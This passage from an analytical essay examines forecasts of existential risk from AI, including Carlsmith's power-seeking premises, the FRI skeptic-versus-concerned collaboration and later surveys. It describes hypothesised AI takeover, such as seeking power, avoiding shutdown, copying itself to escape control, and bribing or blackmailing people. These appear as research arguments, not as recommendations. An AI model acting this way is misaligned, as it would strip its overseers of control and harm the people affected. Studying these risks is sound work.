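Wesley made a better comparison, with a car whose accelerator is stuck. The driver has not crashed yet, but that is little comfort because the car keeps getting faster. Blake accepted the analogy up to a point, but said that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting that the car would crash between mile marker 1 and mile marker 1.1. That objection is good if the danger is spread evenly over the centuries, but weaker if the danger arrives with a technology that both camps expected before 2100.

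### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that split the case for AI risk into six premises and multiplied their probabilities. Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, later asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the probabilities of the same premises. They first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, where more superforecasters joined them. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) compares their answers with Carlsmith's own. The group figures are medians of everyone's last forecast after a final round in May 2023. Open Philanthropy paid for the project.

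Each premise assumes that those above it are true:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build powerful AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Unsafe systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
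| The problem grows until people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| *All six multiplied* | *5%* | *0.2%* |
| *Overall estimate* | *5%* | *1%* |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their first three probabilities multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought it fairly likely that people would have strong reasons to build powerful AI that was hard to make safe, but very unlikely that people would completely lose control of the consequences.

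The last premise is also partly a question of ethics, which Carlsmith gives as a reason for not deferring to the superforecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates to about 0.5%.

The group's overall estimate was five times the product of its medians. This might look like evidence of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, where forecasters get too low a figure by multiplying the probabilities of several premises. When judging a premise, they may fail to assume that the earlier ones are true, or they may avoid figures close to 100%. Someone who gives 80% to each of six premises that should get 99% will end up with 26% instead of 94%. The same habit can lead a concerned forecaster to overestimate the risk. If survival depends on six conditions that should each get 99%, giving each 80% would raise the estimated risk from 6% to 74%.

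But multiplying medians can produce a gap even when no individual has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters each estimate the probability of two premises. One gives 10% to both, another gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives 10% and 90%. Multiplying each forecaster's two figures gives 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. So the gap between 0.2% and 1% does not show that the superforecasters committed the fallacy. The survey did include a direct question about whether their multiplied figures differed from the estimates they would have given without the premises.

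The superforecasters also answered a separate question that did not use the six premises. They gave a 6% chance that, if people developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. Together these estimates imply at least a 2.4% chance of catastrophe, well above 0.2%. But this question covered another 130 years and defined the technology differently, so the comparison is a poor test of whether splitting up the argument lowered their estimates.

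In an online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that the fallacy was a real concern but pointed out that an argument not broken into steps can obscure how many things have to go wrong. He added an appendix that restated the case with fewer premises, and in both positive and negative forms. This seems the right approach, because forecasters who multiply the probabilities in both forms and get incompatible answers learn that at least one of their figures is wrong.

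A year after the report, Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to more than 10%, according to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. The superforecasters' figures moved him only somewhat the other way. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people saw less risk than he did. He also admitted that if high figures from them would have made him more confident, low ones had to make him at least a little less confident.

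### Whose claim is extraordinary?

Rosenberg and colleagues write that both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity has been around for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants reasoned from what humans had done to other species, and found it extraordinary to claim that humanity would go on surviving alongside something smarter.

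The saying makes sense as a rule about probability. Someone who starts with a low probability needs strong evidence to reach a high one. Expressed as odds, 0.1% is 1 to 999 and 25% is 1 to 3. To move from 0.1% to 25%, a skeptic would need evidence about 333 times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A concerned participant would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to come down to 0.1%. The evidence each of them needs depends on their starting probability, and the rule doesn't determine what that should be.

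The two claims also differ in what they assume. Extinction by 2100 requires dangerous AI to arrive and then kill everyone before the deadline, whereas the claim about survival alongside smarter AI assumes that such AI already exists. Once it exists, humanity either survives or doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or higher. It is hard to call an outcome that likely extraordinary, and perhaps neither outcome is.

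A court acquits when the prosecution fails to meet its burden of proof, but a forecaster still has to give a number. Ike, a skeptic, saw no convincing argument that justified "a high degree of certainty" that an advanced AI would decide to eliminate or subjugate nearly all humans. A concerned participant could agree and still put the risk at 20%, because that forecast doesn't require a high degree of certainty. Blake, asked to state the concerned side's best arguments, wrote that the skeptics had given no convincing reason to dismiss instrumental convergence. But many risks deserve a forecast of only 1% even though no one has given a convincing reason to dismiss them.

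Deciding what to do about a risk requires less proof than believing it will happen. Blake thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. When asked for the best arguments for concern, skeptics were much more likely than concerned participants to mention caution about unlikely but extreme dangers.

### Instrumental convergence and what counts as evidence

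Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, because these would help with almost any goal. The argument that this endangers humanity takes further steps. People control most of the resources and can switch an AI off. An AI with a goal therefore has a reason to take control away from them, if it is capable enough and does not care about people for their own sake.

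Many concerned participants treated this argument as evidence about what advanced AI would probably do. The skeptics mostly accepted that the steps were possible but wanted to see them happen. Gus followed the argument but said he had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to learn to distrust them. Blake quoted a researcher who admitted that claims about AI risk can't be checked by observation or by mathematics that clearly fits the problem. As a warning, Blake also listed earlier theories of catastrophe that had come to little, including the population bomb, the panic over Halley's Comet, and the Y2K fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium.

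Blake's list is also a reference class, and it has the usual problems. It leaves out theoretical warnings that proved correct, and Y2K may not belong on it because programmers spent years fixing the fault in advance. But Stella, who was on the concerned side, thought the skeptics had a point here. Summarising their best arguments, Stella wrote that long chains of reasoning that use vague concepts like "intelligence" and have no direct evidence are often wrong.

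Wesley did not think the case was convoluted, and argued that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, seem to be making progress, and do not know how to control what it would want. This argument is much shorter than the skeptics' chains only because it describes the present and assumes that disaster follows by default. A skeptic can accept that description and still expect people to learn how to control AI before it matters.

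The most technical exchange was about whether the argument applies to AI as engineers build it. Eve, a skeptic, posted an essay by Andrei Plakhov of the Russian technology company Yandex. In the classic version of the argument, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible takes over the world because more clips are always better. Plakhov argued that engineers give systems limited goals, with penalties for using too much time or money, so making a billion clips in six months could score better than making a quadrillion in a year. A badly designed system might still steal or get workers killed, he wrote, but it would have no reason to end the world.

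Wesley answered with a mathematical paper and said its results also covered agents with limited goals. Such agents might still seek power. An AI that needs only 1,000 clips and calculates a 99% chance that it has made them can still raise that chance slightly, for instance by making sure nobody switches it off. Plakhov's penalties are meant to outweigh that small gain. Whether they would succeed depends on whether engineers get the penalties right and how easily a very capable system could seize control.

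Eve objected that the paper never addressed penalties of this kind. Dean, also a skeptic, doubted that a general AI trained on human data would have such simple goals. Wesley conceded that the paper was not a general proof of AI risk. It seems to answer the claim that limited goals make the argument invalid, but it can't show how often real systems would seek power or how far they would go. Wesley thought that the petty theft Plakhov expected and a loss of human control might come from the same kind of reasoning, carried out by systems of very different power. Neither of them settled whether this was true, which was probably the most useful question in the exchange.

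Demonstrations would not have resolved the whole disagreement either. A moderator asked Blake to imagine that, by 2030, an AI told to make a dinner reservation tried to copy itself widely, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Blake called this only "somewhat useful" as a test, because Blake already found such behaviour plausible and thought a limited warning might even lower the risk by alerting people. Proof of serious physical harm would change Blake's forecast slightly.

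A skeptic who multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps can ask for evidence, get it, and still give a forecast below 1% without changing their standard of proof. In the four-step example, a demonstration that made hostile goals certain would raise that step from 20% to 100%, but the total only from 0.16% to 0.8%. For the forecast to rise much further, the demonstration would also have to change the skeptic's view of the other steps. It might, since an AI escaping human control once would also be evidence about how well people can stop it.

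### Two later studies of the disagreement

If skeptics didn't know the main arguments, the remedy would be to explain them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, to look for signs of this. Participants rated their familiarity with various concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI. Their answers tended to cluster around two views of AI, either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may not be able to control. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research.

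According to Field's table, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37% in the table knew at least a little about it.) But the average ratings for individual statements suggest that knowing the term made less difference than one might expect:

| Statement, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
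|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups nearly agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. They disagreed much more about whether people could switch it off. Carlsmith's superforecasters had also disagreed with him mainly about the later steps, which concern whether people contain a dangerous system.

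Field's survey cannot show that unfamiliarity causes skepticism. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. Several of FRI's skeptics could discuss instrumental convergence in detail but remained unpersuaded. The sample is also weak. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people who received the survey answered it. At most about ten were safety researchers, and most of those came through the Cambridge fellowship with which Field was affiliated.

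*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. The models split each argument into premises and labelled each one as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs, including arguments by guests who had never met, and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted.

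On existential risk, 82% of the opposing pairs reached conclusions that contradicted each other. The models traced 40% of the underlying conflicts to causal claims, 26% to forecasts, 19% to current facts, and 11% to value judgments, although current facts made up 39% of the premises. So the guests argued mainly about how AI would develop and what would follow, and much less about what it could already do or whether extinction would be bad.

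One of the pairs illustrates Teshi's two defaults. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave three separate arguments for optimism, so his view could survive the failure of one safeguard. One argument was that people would have AI assistants to block manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave a single argument in which safety has to hold forever, so his conclusion required only one irreversible failure. He reasoned that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely and that existential risks allow no second chance.

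The study also provides a limited test of the complaint that pessimists rely on unusually long chains. Across all the AI topics in the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, a statistically clear but small difference. This does not refute the skeptics' point about multiplication, because the study counted premises, not the events needed for extinction.

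Podcast guests are an odd sample of expert opinion, because one host chose them and they were talking to a general audience. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. That is reassuring about the extraction, but it is weaker evidence of how well the models sorted the conflicts between arguments.

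Koçak and colleagues think their results agree with those of the adversarial collaboration, since both point to causal models and forecasts rather than moral conflict. The results do agree on this, but none of their five labels covers a disagreement about how much a theoretical argument should count before anyone has observed what it predicts. If two guests accepted the same argument for instrumental convergence, and one gave it great weight while the other waited for a demonstration, the models would probably label this a conflict between their forecasts. FRI's participants had eight weeks to discover that they also disagreed about how much weight to give such arguments.

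## How far the estimates moved, and why

Participants in the tournament exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts, but Karger found "minimal convergence" between them, and the AI experts' final median for extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out soon afterwards. According to "The Extinction Tournament" (2023), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, and most of them kept their old estimates. (Given the date, this may be a loose description of the follow-up study.)

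The follow-up gives a more detailed picture, because Rosenberg and colleagues list every participant's first and last forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | First forecast | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
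| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The final mean given for the concerned group is probably an error, since the individual forecasts average 23.4%. The two groups' forecasts still did not overlap at the end, but by then the lowest concerned forecast was only 0.4 percentage points above the highest skeptic forecast.

How much the camps converged depends on the scale. The gap between their medians fell about 20%, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. But percentage points are a poor measure of persuasion, because evidence multiplies the odds. The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of the odds counts as the same distance, the gap shrank by only about 8%, and the skeptics' tiny rise accounts for roughly two-fifths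 of that.

The median skeptic's odds rose by a factor of 1.2, but they would have had to rise by a factor of 333 to reach the concerned group's initial median.

Even these small shifts in the medians came from one person in each camp. The sixth-highest concerned forecast was Participant 6's both times, and it went from 25% to 20%. If Participant 6 had stayed put, the concerned median would still have been 25%. Participant 17 likewise went from 0.1% to 0.12% and took the skeptics' median along. (FRI numbers the participants in this list and doesn't link the numbers to aliases such as Gus or Wesley.)

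### What moved the concerned participants

Five of the 11 concerned participants ended where they had started, and nobody in the group went up. These are the six who came down:

| Participant | First | Last | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% | An AI takeover might not lead to extinction |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | Growing public concern made a slowdown of AI research more likely |
| 6 | 25% | 20% | Relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
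| 7 | 22.9% | 17.5% | A reference class of past extinctions was less bleak than they had thought |
| 8 | 21% | 18% | The EU and US now seemed fairly likely to pass useful regulation |
| 11 | 4% | 2.4% | None |

The concerned group's six forecasts fell by a total of 55 percentage points. The three people who said they were responding to public or political reactions in the news of spring 2023 (Participants 2, 6 and 8) account for 38 of those points. Participant 2, who alone accounts for 30, mentioned a public statement that most of the field's leading figures had just made.

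The debate may also have contributed. Participant 8 admitted leaving regulation out of their original reasoning, an omission skeptics had complained about. In a call, Blake had warned Wesley against looking only at the technology, because people and their political institutions would decide what happened. A participant who had heard that argument for weeks might have paid more attention when governments began to react. The participants' explanations are too short to separate the effect of the debate from that of the governments' reactions, and the participants may not have been able to separate them either.

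Concerned participants also seem to have misjudged what would change their forecasts. When FRI asked about particular AI policies, they often expected their forecasts to change little if governments adopted them, but three participants then changed their forecasts because governments might adopt those policies.

Participant 1 is the clearest case of a concerned participant changing their estimates because of the project, and credited both the forum discussions and the short forecasting exercises. Participant 1 came to assign a 10% chance to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, perhaps because the AI needs a long time to use up the Earth's resources, or because it keeps humans around to trade with distant aliens. Participant 1 moved toward the skeptics on extinction by becoming less sure that people would die out after losing control, but did not say that control would be easier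 to keep.

### What moved the skeptics

Ten of the 11 skeptics changed their number. Five raised it and four lowered it, and the tenth, Participant 22, only corrected a typing error. Participant 22 had meant to enter one in a million but had entered one in ten million. (FRI's table shows the mistaken entry as 0.0000001%, which is one in a billion, so someone probably copied a fraction into a column of percentages.)

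Some changes had little to do with AI. Participant 13 went from 1.5% to 1% to match their own calculations on another question. Participant 18 first raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died later. While preparing for a call, they worked out that a world economy below $1 trillion would mean the death of at least 85% of the population, and lowered their estimate to 0.2%. But Participant 18 also learned how worried some of AI's own developers were, including Geoffrey Hinton, and came to think that separate military AI systems might act as a firewall against a hostile one.

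Other skeptics accepted some arguments for concern. Participant 15 went from 0.4% to 1.1%, the largest rise in percentage points among the skeptics, because of the period when AIs would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior. Participant 15 also gave more weight to the possibility of an AI that had no connection to people or had picked up human aggression. Participant 17 thought people might come to depend on AI so much that they would be reluctant to regulate it. Participant 20, who moved from 0.05% to 0.07%, still did not believe in paper-clip scenarios but thought 77 years was a long time to be certain about.

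Participant 12 had the highest forecast of any skeptic, at 3%. Partway through, they raised the risk they attached to instrumental convergence to 4% after discussing it with someone whose name FRI removed. After the project formally ended, they lowered their forecast to 2% because open-source work on AI was dwindling and regulation looked likely to slow the technology. News about regulation had a similar effect on three people in the concerned camp. The before-and-after figures show only the fall from 3% to 2%, not the temporary effect of instrumental convergence, the concerned side's main theoretical argument.

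Two skeptics changed their estimates by reasoning about forecasts rather than about AI. Participant 19 had lowered their forecast to well below 0.1% without explanation, then doubled it to 0.02% because most people's forecasts were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds".

Participant 21 put the chance of changing their mind in the next seven years at about 50%, and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. This suggests that the forecast was already too low, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. If a forecast has a 50% chance of staying the same and a 50% chance of rising tenfold, it should already be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times as high. Participant 21 raised their forecast tenfold, and later did so again with, by their own account, "very little in the way of logic". The second change took the forecast from four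 zeros after the decimal point to three, which is an increase, although FRI's table lists it as a decrease.

These forecasts were so low that multiplying them by 100 had no visible effect on the group's mean. The mean fell while the median rose, mainly because the two skeptics with the highest forecasts lowered them by a combined 1.5 percentage points.

### Did any precedent change a forecast?

Only Participant 7 reported changing a forecast because of new evidence about a precedent. In their table of forecasts, Rosenberg and colleagues describe that precedent as the extinction of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, but in the main text they describe it as the extinction of non-human species. Participant 7's note calls it only "my reference class", and FRI removed the link to the evidence to protect the participant's identity.

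All the other human species are gone, so new evidence could make that class less bleak only by suggesting that *Homo sapiens* played a smaller part in their extinction. For non-human species, new evidence could simply suggest that fewer had died out.

Either way, this is the best sign in either study that a precedent affected a forecast. The concerned camp had used such extinctions to argue that the risk was high, but learning more about them led Participant 7, a member of that camp, to cut the estimated odds of catastrophe by 29%.

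Participant 15 also made a historical comparison, calling the dangerous period before AI is clearly superior a possible "Thucydides Trap". This is the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace an established one, as Athens threatened Sparta. But Participant 15 cited no new evidence about past wars, and may have thought of the danger before the comparison.

People's stated reasoning can also have little influence on their forecasts. Participant 16 had forecast 0.2%, but their answers to a series of questions based on Carlsmith's premises gave a result of about 0.002%. They then lowered their forecast only to 0.1%, about 50 times the calculated figure. They explained that they had been "hedging up", partly because 2100 was so far away and partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, which are sensible reasons for distrusting the calculation.

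Analogies may also be only loosely connected to participants' estimates. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous will probably find the mammoths a good comparison, while someone who doesn't may prefer the cockroaches, and each would then cite the analogy as a reason for their estimate. The forum posts would look the same whether the analogy had shaped the estimate or the participant had found it later to justify one.

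To tell these apart, the organisers would have had to show the species argument to a randomly chosen group of participants and withhold it from the rest. Neither study did this, and neither had a control group of similar people who forecast twice without a debate in between, which would have shown how far the news alone moved opinion.

The news could have moved the estimates a long way. Alexander reports that the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% about a year later, nearly tripling the odds. That rise covers a longer period and a different kind of catastrophe from the follow-up, so it can't replace the missing control group. The concerned participants' forecasts fell while the Metaculus estimate rose, so one can't assume that the spring's events pushed everyone the same way.

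### Had the two sides understood each other?

Alexander's complaint that participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk drew on an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament and was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought the organisers had spread the attempts at persuasion over too many questions. They asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and look at even more, but he would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant, Damien Laird, wrote that comments and chat messages became rarer as the tournament went on.

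McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so his remarks on expertise may not apply to the others. FRI describes its expert sample as including well-published AI researchers from leading university and company labs. McCluskey's complaint about thin discussion is harder to dismiss because it concerns the design all participants shared.

McCluskey also thought many of the superforecasters were wrong to suspect that recent progress in AI was the same sort of hype that had disappointed people before, but he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning, and the problem began to look solvable to them.

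But hype can explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the AI experts' 3%, which didn't assume AGI. The two groups also gave similar forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030. McCluskey replied that people could agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about whether they showed general intelligence or just skill at narrow tasks. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the superforecasters' estimate stayed low when they were told to assume AGI.

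In the follow-up, which dealt only with AI, the median skeptic's 80 hours was the most that FRI would pay for. At the end, a survey asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. FRI grouped the answers, which makes it possible to compare what each camp argued with what its opponents thought it argued. ("Alignment" here means getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to have.)

| Camp | Its own argument | In the other camp's summaries? |
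|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Many things would have to go wrong | Yes |
| Skeptics | Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Skeptics | Theory should count for little without real cases | Yes |
| Skeptics | People can probably solve alignment and control | Yes |
| Skeptics | There is little evidence that AI would want to harm many people | Not as a separate point |
| Skeptics | 2100 is too soon | Not as a separate point |
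| Concerned | Many things would have to go right | No |
| Concerned | Base rates are of little use here | Yes |
| Concerned | AI is progressing fast | Yes |
| Concerned | Instrumental convergence is likely | Yes |
| Concerned | Alignment is a hard, unsolved problem | Yes |
| Concerned | Incentives will make developers careless | Yes |

Nine of the 12 match. The concerned group didn't list two of the arguments separately, but both came up to some extent. Xander, for instance, mentioned that AGI might be harder to build than comparisons with the brain suggest.

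None of the skeptics' summaries mentioned the argument that survival might need many things to go right, which Teshi called "default-failure" and which is close to the centre of the dispute. Perhaps the skeptics never took it in. But Yael was the only concerned participant who made the point in a survey answer, so the skeptics may not have heard it often, or may not have thought it was one of the three best arguments.

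Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because most of the answers were a sentence or less. Someone could write Kim's "Alignment is unsolved/unsolvable", for example, without knowing why alignment researchers find the problem hard. The study's researchers also sorted the answers and judged how well they matched themselves. A stricter test would have been to mix the skeptics' own arguments with the concerned group's imitations and see whether other skeptics could tell them apart.

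FRI asked participants what they thought of the other group, but not whether they felt it had understood them. Seven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong. Satisfaction is a weak measure of understanding, because people can enjoy a conversation even when neither side understands the other.

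The journalist Dylan Matthews drew a firmer conclusion from the follow-up, arguing that if people disagreed because they lacked information or hadn't heard the opposing view, so much exposure to both would have changed their minds more. His argument answers the crudest version of Alexander's complaint well, that skeptics had never heard the case for concern.

It works less well for the tournament's other superforecasters. FRI chose the skeptics partly for the quality of their reasoning, so they may have understood the concerned experts' case better than most of their colleagues from the start. People exposed to an argument also may not weigh it fairly if they spend the time looking for its flaws.

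### Why people who understood each other might not move

FRI's researchers have offered different explanations for the lack of movement. In the 2024 report on the follow-up, they thought it might not be surprising, because the two groups had started with different assumptions and got little new evidence about what AI would do from reading comments and talking to one another. On this account, a perfectly rational person could understand every argument and still end up near their first forecast.

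Karger and colleagues gave a less charitable explanation in their 2025 paper on the tournament. They argued that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory requires, but less so if participants had looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs. People can do this more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support of this idea, the paper points out that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

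Someone who honestly expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s could also produce that pattern, with ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The evidence about these proponents doesn't show whether the skeptics were searching for confirmation, and a forecast of one in a million is about as extreme as forecasts get.

FRI's staff also noticed that skeptics tended to spend longer on each question, meet deadlines more often and answer emails more readily. Some early readers of the 2024 report suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experience. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, so these are only impressions of temperament. They might also reflect recruitment, since most of the skeptics were recruited from people who forecast as a serious hobby or job.

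Rosenberg and colleagues changed the follow-up's subtitle from "Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration" to "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration" when they published it in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The more pessimistic subtitle fits how little the estimates moved, but small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in other such projects about whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of these scholars had run studies together that showed where each theory held, but FRI's participants had no such results because the event they disagreed about had not happened.

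Alexander moved further than the median concerned participant just by reading about the tournament. He lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% because so many capable people disagreed with him, although he thought the skeptical arguments he had seen were poor. He then noted that the experts and superforecasters had also known that capable people disagreed with them and had hardly moved, and he jokingly took this as permission to lower his estimate no further.

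## How the gap depends on the time span and the outcome

The follow-up's main figures, 20% and 0.12%, are estimates for one extreme outcome by one date. At a participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed both camps on a wider range of outcomes, some up to a thousand years away. The camps were much closer on many of these, and the skeptics were more worried about a few.

### What both camps expected by 2100

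Both camps thought powerful AI was very likely to arrive by 2100, with a median forecast of 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Over 60% of a standing panel of American economists would have to agree that AI had reached this level.

They disagreed about what would follow. These were the median forecasts for 2100, on the assumption that nothing other than AI wipes out humanity first:

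| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction on purpose | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, more than halves the population, short of extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI in use, very low well-being, mainly because people use it to do harm | 2% | 4% |
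| Powerful AI in use, very low well-being, mainly because of the AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, middling well-being | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, very high well-being | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists, but people do not deploy it widely | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Something else | 4% | 1% |

Well-being here is the average score out of 10 that people in the median country give their own lives. "Very low" means below 4 and "very high" means above 8. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

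The two groups' medians differ by a factor of hundreds on AI causing extinction, whether intentionally or not. Outside the three extinction rows, they differ by at most a factor of about five. The skeptics even considered it twice as likely as the concerned group did that people would use AI to make life miserable. FRI's example of this was a global surveillance state.

The concerned participants considered the best outcome on their list the most likely, and they gave it nearly three times the probability that the skeptics did. The skeptics gave more probability to the middling outcomes, in which people live about as well as they do now or never use powerful AI widely.

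### Bad outcomes over a thousand years

FRI grouped six of these outcomes as bad: the three kinds of extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and the two outcomes with very low well-being. For each of three periods, it asked how likely it was that at least one of them would occur.

| At least one bad outcome | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
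| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues cite these totals in their abstract as a sign of greater agreement.

The concerned group's medians for the three periods add up to 39%, close to its total of 40%, but the skeptics' add up to 39.6%, well above their total of 30%. As with the multiplied medians for Carlsmith's premises, this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose three forecasters each give 10% to two of the periods and 0% to the other, and each gives 0% to a different period. Each forecaster's total is 20%, so the median total is 20%. But in each period two of the three forecasters said 10%, so each period's median is 10% and the medians add up to 30%. The skeptics may have disagreed about timing in a similar way.

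As Rosenberg and colleagues note, the skeptics spread their probability over the thousand years more evenly than the concerned group did, but the periods differ greatly in length. The skeptics' medians work out at about 10% per century until 2100, 12% for the next century and 2.4% per century after that, so they saw the 22nd century as the most dangerous. James told Stella in a call that his view of the risk would be very different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought AI would take time to surpass people, more time to become misaligned, and a long time after that to kill everyone.

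If none of the six things has happened by 2100, then going by the medians, the skeptics would still see about a one in four chance of a bad outcome over the following 923 years, while the concerned group would see less than a one in ten chance. The concerned participants presumably thought that people who had lived alongside very powerful AI for decades would have found a way to control it.

### When AI would displace humans

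The concerned group's median forecast was that AI would become as dominant over people as people are over other species in 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, about four centuries later. FRI described this level of dominance as AI having "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future".

Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never", which FRI takes to mean they saw a less than 50% chance that AI would ever do this. One person in each camp gave no answer, so the skeptics' median comes from at most ten answers. With ten, the median would be halfway between the two middle answers, so 2450 may not be a date that any skeptic gave.

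The question both camps answered included a comparison with other species, which the concerned camp often uses, and this set a high threshold. AI could run most companies and many governments and still have less power over people than people have over chickens. A skeptic could therefore give a very late date and still expect AI to be capable of great harm long before then.

Even so, 2450 is 350 years after the date by which the skeptics were 90% sure of powerful AI. Some of them expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are harder for machines than many kinds of reasoning, and thought that AI would need physical skills to gain control of resources. They expected slow adoption to add to the delay. Quentin, a concerned participant, replied that AI could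 do without robots by bribing or blackmailing people, or by working entirely through computer systems. FRI would still like to study this 350-year gap further.

### Is killing everyone too hard?

Several skeptics thought that an AI might kill many people but would struggle to kill them all. Flint pointed out that people are resilient and live in very different places and conditions. Some would survive in remote areas, and a society under attack would fight back. The concerned participants took this seriously. Pascal, summarising the skeptics' case, put the chance of killing everyone with existing technology at around 0.1%.

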